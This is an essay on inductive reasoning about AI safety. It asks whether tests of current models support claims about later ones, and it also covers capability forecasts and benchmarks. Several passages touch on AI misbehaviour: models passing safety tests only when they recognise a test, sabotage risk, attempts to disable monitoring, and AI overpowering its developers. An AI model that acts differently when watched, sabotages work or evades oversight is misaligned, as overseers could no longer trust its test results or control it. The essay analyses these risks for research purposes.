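Nobody seems to have applied the Popper–Miller theorem to this question, so the example below doesn't come from the literature. The closest source is *A design concept for superintelligent machines*, a physician's draft on the forum LessWrong. It cites Popper and Miller's proof when discussing the knowledge in AI models, and takes it to show that observation can't support the truth of a theory. That claim goes beyond the theorem, which here implies only that good test results lower the probability of the conditional factor,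 "if the tested models have P, so does the later one".

### Three hypotheses about the later model

Suppose there are three possibilities:

- A: P holds in the tested models and in the later one.
- B: P holds in the tested models but fails in the later one.
- C: The two cases are unconnected, and P has an independent chance of one half in each.

Nina, Olga and Piotr all give C a probability of 0.4, but they disagree about A and B. Then tests show that the models have P.

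| Observer | Priors for A, B and C | *f* before and after *e* | Support for *f* | Support for "*f* or *e*" | Support for "*f* or not *e*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Olga | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.75 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Piotr | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The conditional factor in the last column loses probability for all three observers, even though Olga has become more confident about the later model, Piotr has become less confident, and Nina's confidence hasn't changed. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether present models are evidence about future ones. The deduced factor doesn't settle it either. It gains 0.10 for each observer, because it is false only if C is true and P is missing in both cases, and all three give that the same probability.

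A and B both entail *e*, so the test can't change the odds between them, just as white swans here couldn't favour "all swans are white" over "white here, black elsewhere". The test lowers the probability of C, which gave *e* only an even chance, from 0.4 to 0.25. A and B gain the lost 0.15 in proportion to their priors, so most of it goes to A for Olga and to B for Piotr.

More tests of the same kind increase the disagreement. If the company tests ten present models and all of them have P, C becomes negligible. Olga's probability for *f* rises to 0.83 and Piotr's falls to 0.17, so the same evidence has widened the gap between them from an initial 0.4 to 0.67.

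A test on which A and B disagree would help. Suppose that half of B's probability belongs to the claim that P will fail in the next model, and the other half to the claim that it will fail only in some later model. If the company now builds and tests the next model and it has P, the result refutes the first half of B. Piotr's probability for *f*, understood as a claim about the model after that, rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Nina's rises from 0.5 to 0.64 and Olga's from 0.75 to 0.85. For the first time, all three have moved in the same direction. But the test doesn't change the odds between A and the surviving half of B, which are still set by the priors.

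### Reasons to expect a break

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a version of B in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can safely study and correct an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to keep working once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that worked before that point to fail after it, because the stronger system has options the weaker one lacked. On this view, testing more of the weaker models doesn't help much, for the same reason that testing ten models didn't resolve Olga and Piotr's disagreement.

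AI companies themselves give some of the reasons for taking B seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It adds that readers should interpret that absence alongside findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack only when it recognises a test would pass every test it recognised. The results would then show only that the tested models have P under test conditions, which doesn't establish *e*, and inferring how the same models behave in ordinary use would already be an induction.

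The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more general argument about disasters that have never happened. It uses the econometrician Charles Manski's idea of *partial identification*, which applies when data confine an unknown quantity to a range but do not determine where in the range it lies. According to the post, the history of AI so far, which contains no such catastrophe, leaves open a huge range of possible risks, and any single figure within the range reflects a choice of prior and of descriptive language.

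This describes Olga and Piotr well. If they had started with more extreme opinions about A and B, they could have ended with almost any probability between 0 and 1 after ten good results. But the post's conclusion holds only for hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything short of the catastrophe. A theory on which advanced AI systems turn against their developers will often also predict something milder and earlier, such as attempts to disable monitoring, and researchers can check whether present models do this. The range is as wide as the post says only if nobody can derive such predictions.

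One response is to stop averaging over the hypotheses. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, starts from the same difficulty, that several hypotheses can explain past data and still predict different futures. The paper behind it, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proposes searching for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and cautious, meaning it predicts a high probability of harm. An AI system would then reject any action that looks too dangerous under that hypothesis.

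A crude version with A, B and C shows why this is attractive. When Nina averages over the hypotheses, she gives the later model an even chance of lacking P. If she instead plans for the worst hypothesis she finds plausible, she has to plan for B, under which the model certainly lacks P. Olga gives B a probability of only 0.125 after the first test, but she has to make the same plan unless she thinks 0.125 is low enough to ignore. So they no longer need to agree on the odds between A and B, but they do need to agree on when a hypothesis is too improbable to worry about. The drawback is that a cautious system will refuse many harmless actions.

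### Reasons to expect continuity

The case for A relies on similarity between the tested model and its successor. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and judged this risk very low but not negligible. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued that its conclusion applied to future models within a specified scope.

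It is sensible to limit the scope of such an argument. A new model that is trained by much the same methods as the old one, and is only slightly more capable, resembles it in most respects that could affect P. Few people would give B a high prior for that model. Limiting the scope in this way follows Norton's material theory of induction, since the inference rests on facts about these particular models.

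Many slight increases in capability can add up to a large one. If each new model has a 2 per cent chance of losing P, given that the last one had it, then P has only about a one-half chance of surviving 35 steps. Developers can reduce the problem by testing again at each step, provided the tests detect the loss of P before it does any damage. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this condition holds at the step that matters most to them.

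### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do have the same structure, and some are now old enough to check. To measure a model's *time horizon*, METR times human experts on a range of tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time.

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covered 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. It estimated with 80 per cent confidence that, if the trend continued and carried over to real work, an AI able to do software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If growth instead continued at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, such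 an AI could arrive as soon as early 2027.

In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* plotted three possible continuations of the time-horizon curve: doubling every seven months, doubling every three and a half months, or doubling at the faster rate for a while before returning to the slower one by the end of the year. Measurements made before the slowdown is due cannot favour permanent fast growth over temporary fast growth, but the predictions for constant seven-month and three-and-a-half-month doubling differ straight away.

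Even so, the result for one new model did little to distinguish the two trends. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later. Starting from five hours, the slower trend predicts about 6.4 hours for the successor and the faster trend about 8.2. METR estimated 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which included both predictions. The test had too few very long tasks to measure such a capable model precisely. Cotra still concluded in March that her January forecast, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, was much too conservative.

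In April, the research group Epoch AI compared the candidates more systematically in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. When curves disagree about data already collected, this kind of test can raise or lower the support for each, whatever anyone thought of them beforehand.

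According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times that pace wouldn't have surprised it. The comparison period already included most of the faster growth reported in the 2025 study. However, that study tracked the time horizons of leading models from any company, while the November estimate relied on an index of Anthropic's own models. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

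Anyone who inferred in early 2025 that AI models would go on completing longer tasks was therefore right, though anyone who relied on the seven-month figure expected too little. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that naively extrapolating from the November finding puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, perhaps less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz grants that one could still appear. The hypothesis that progress will accelerate until it meets a bottleneck in 2027 fits METR's evidence just as well as the hypothesis that it will keep accelerating. Choosing between them requires knowing what drives the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI's help with research, but also says in its *Independent Assessment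 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Judging research proposals

A trend in one ability may not extend to another. The tasks behind these trends mostly have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements and adds tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. On one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. On the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard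 for its employees on the group's own work, although two of the six lead its index of capabilities.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Models had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Two other models that do very well on general tests of AI agents scored near 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

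A score of 60 per cent on 92 pairs is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. A model that guesses would reach it about 4 per cent of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, at least one would reach it about a third of the time. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at about 10 percentage points, and say this makes it hard to compare models.

The same reasoning applies to the two scores near 50 per cent. Suppose that, if research judgment had kept pace with those models' other abilities, each would agree with the researchers 70 per cent of the time. A score of exactly half would be about 3,000 times as likely if a model were guessing as if it had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, but only about 6.5 times as likely as if it had a 60 per cent chance. The true ratios are less extreme because some proposals appear in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent.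 Scores near 50 per cent are therefore good evidence that research judgment hasn't improved that much, but they can't rule out that the two models are slightly better than guessing, as Fable 5 may be.

These scores are not good evidence that later models will fail, either. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it, and they think future models could close the gap with humans. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* suggests that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 performed at their best, since the researchers seem to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. If that is right, a low score may reflect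 the test conditions more than the models' ability, which another test with more time and web search could check.

### The critical rationalist objection

Popper would have objected to the extrapolations even before anyone checked them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he distinguished trends from laws. A trend depends on conditions that may change, so one that has lasted centuries can end within a decade. He also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, since we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Deutsch develops this argument and calls forecasts that depend on ideas nobody has had yet "prophecy" rather than prediction.

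The history of AI gives this view some support. Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A curve fitted to models from 2019 to 2023 contained no information about that invention, so anyone who extrapolated it was assuming that researchers' next inventions would be about as useful as their earlier ones.

Still, one can sometimes predict the effect of discoveries without predicting the discoveries themselves. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many. METR's extrapolation was this kind of estimate, and the faster alternative that came with it turned out to be more accurate. Popper could reply that insurers have reasons to expect the causes of fires to stay much the same, whereas a new invention changes the causes of progress. That is a good reason to use wide intervals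 for AI, and perhaps to give more weight to hypotheses like B, but it doesn't show that the past trend has no bearing on the future.

The more useful part of the Popperian view is its demand for forecasts that could soon turn out wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies this demand to Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, which the post considers only about 6 per cent likely. It defines "powerful AI" precisely enough for the prediction to fail, describes what would have to happen along the way, and says it is unfortunate that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions. Piotr could do the same for B by saying which model will lose P and what people should notice first. If he says the next model, a single test may refute him.

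Some versions of B don't allow this. The claim that P will hold until a model is able to overpower its developers, and then fail without warning, rules out nothing that a test of weaker models could reveal. Popper's followers can fairly object that those tests can't count against it. But a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and deciding this one would require observing a model that nobody could safely test.
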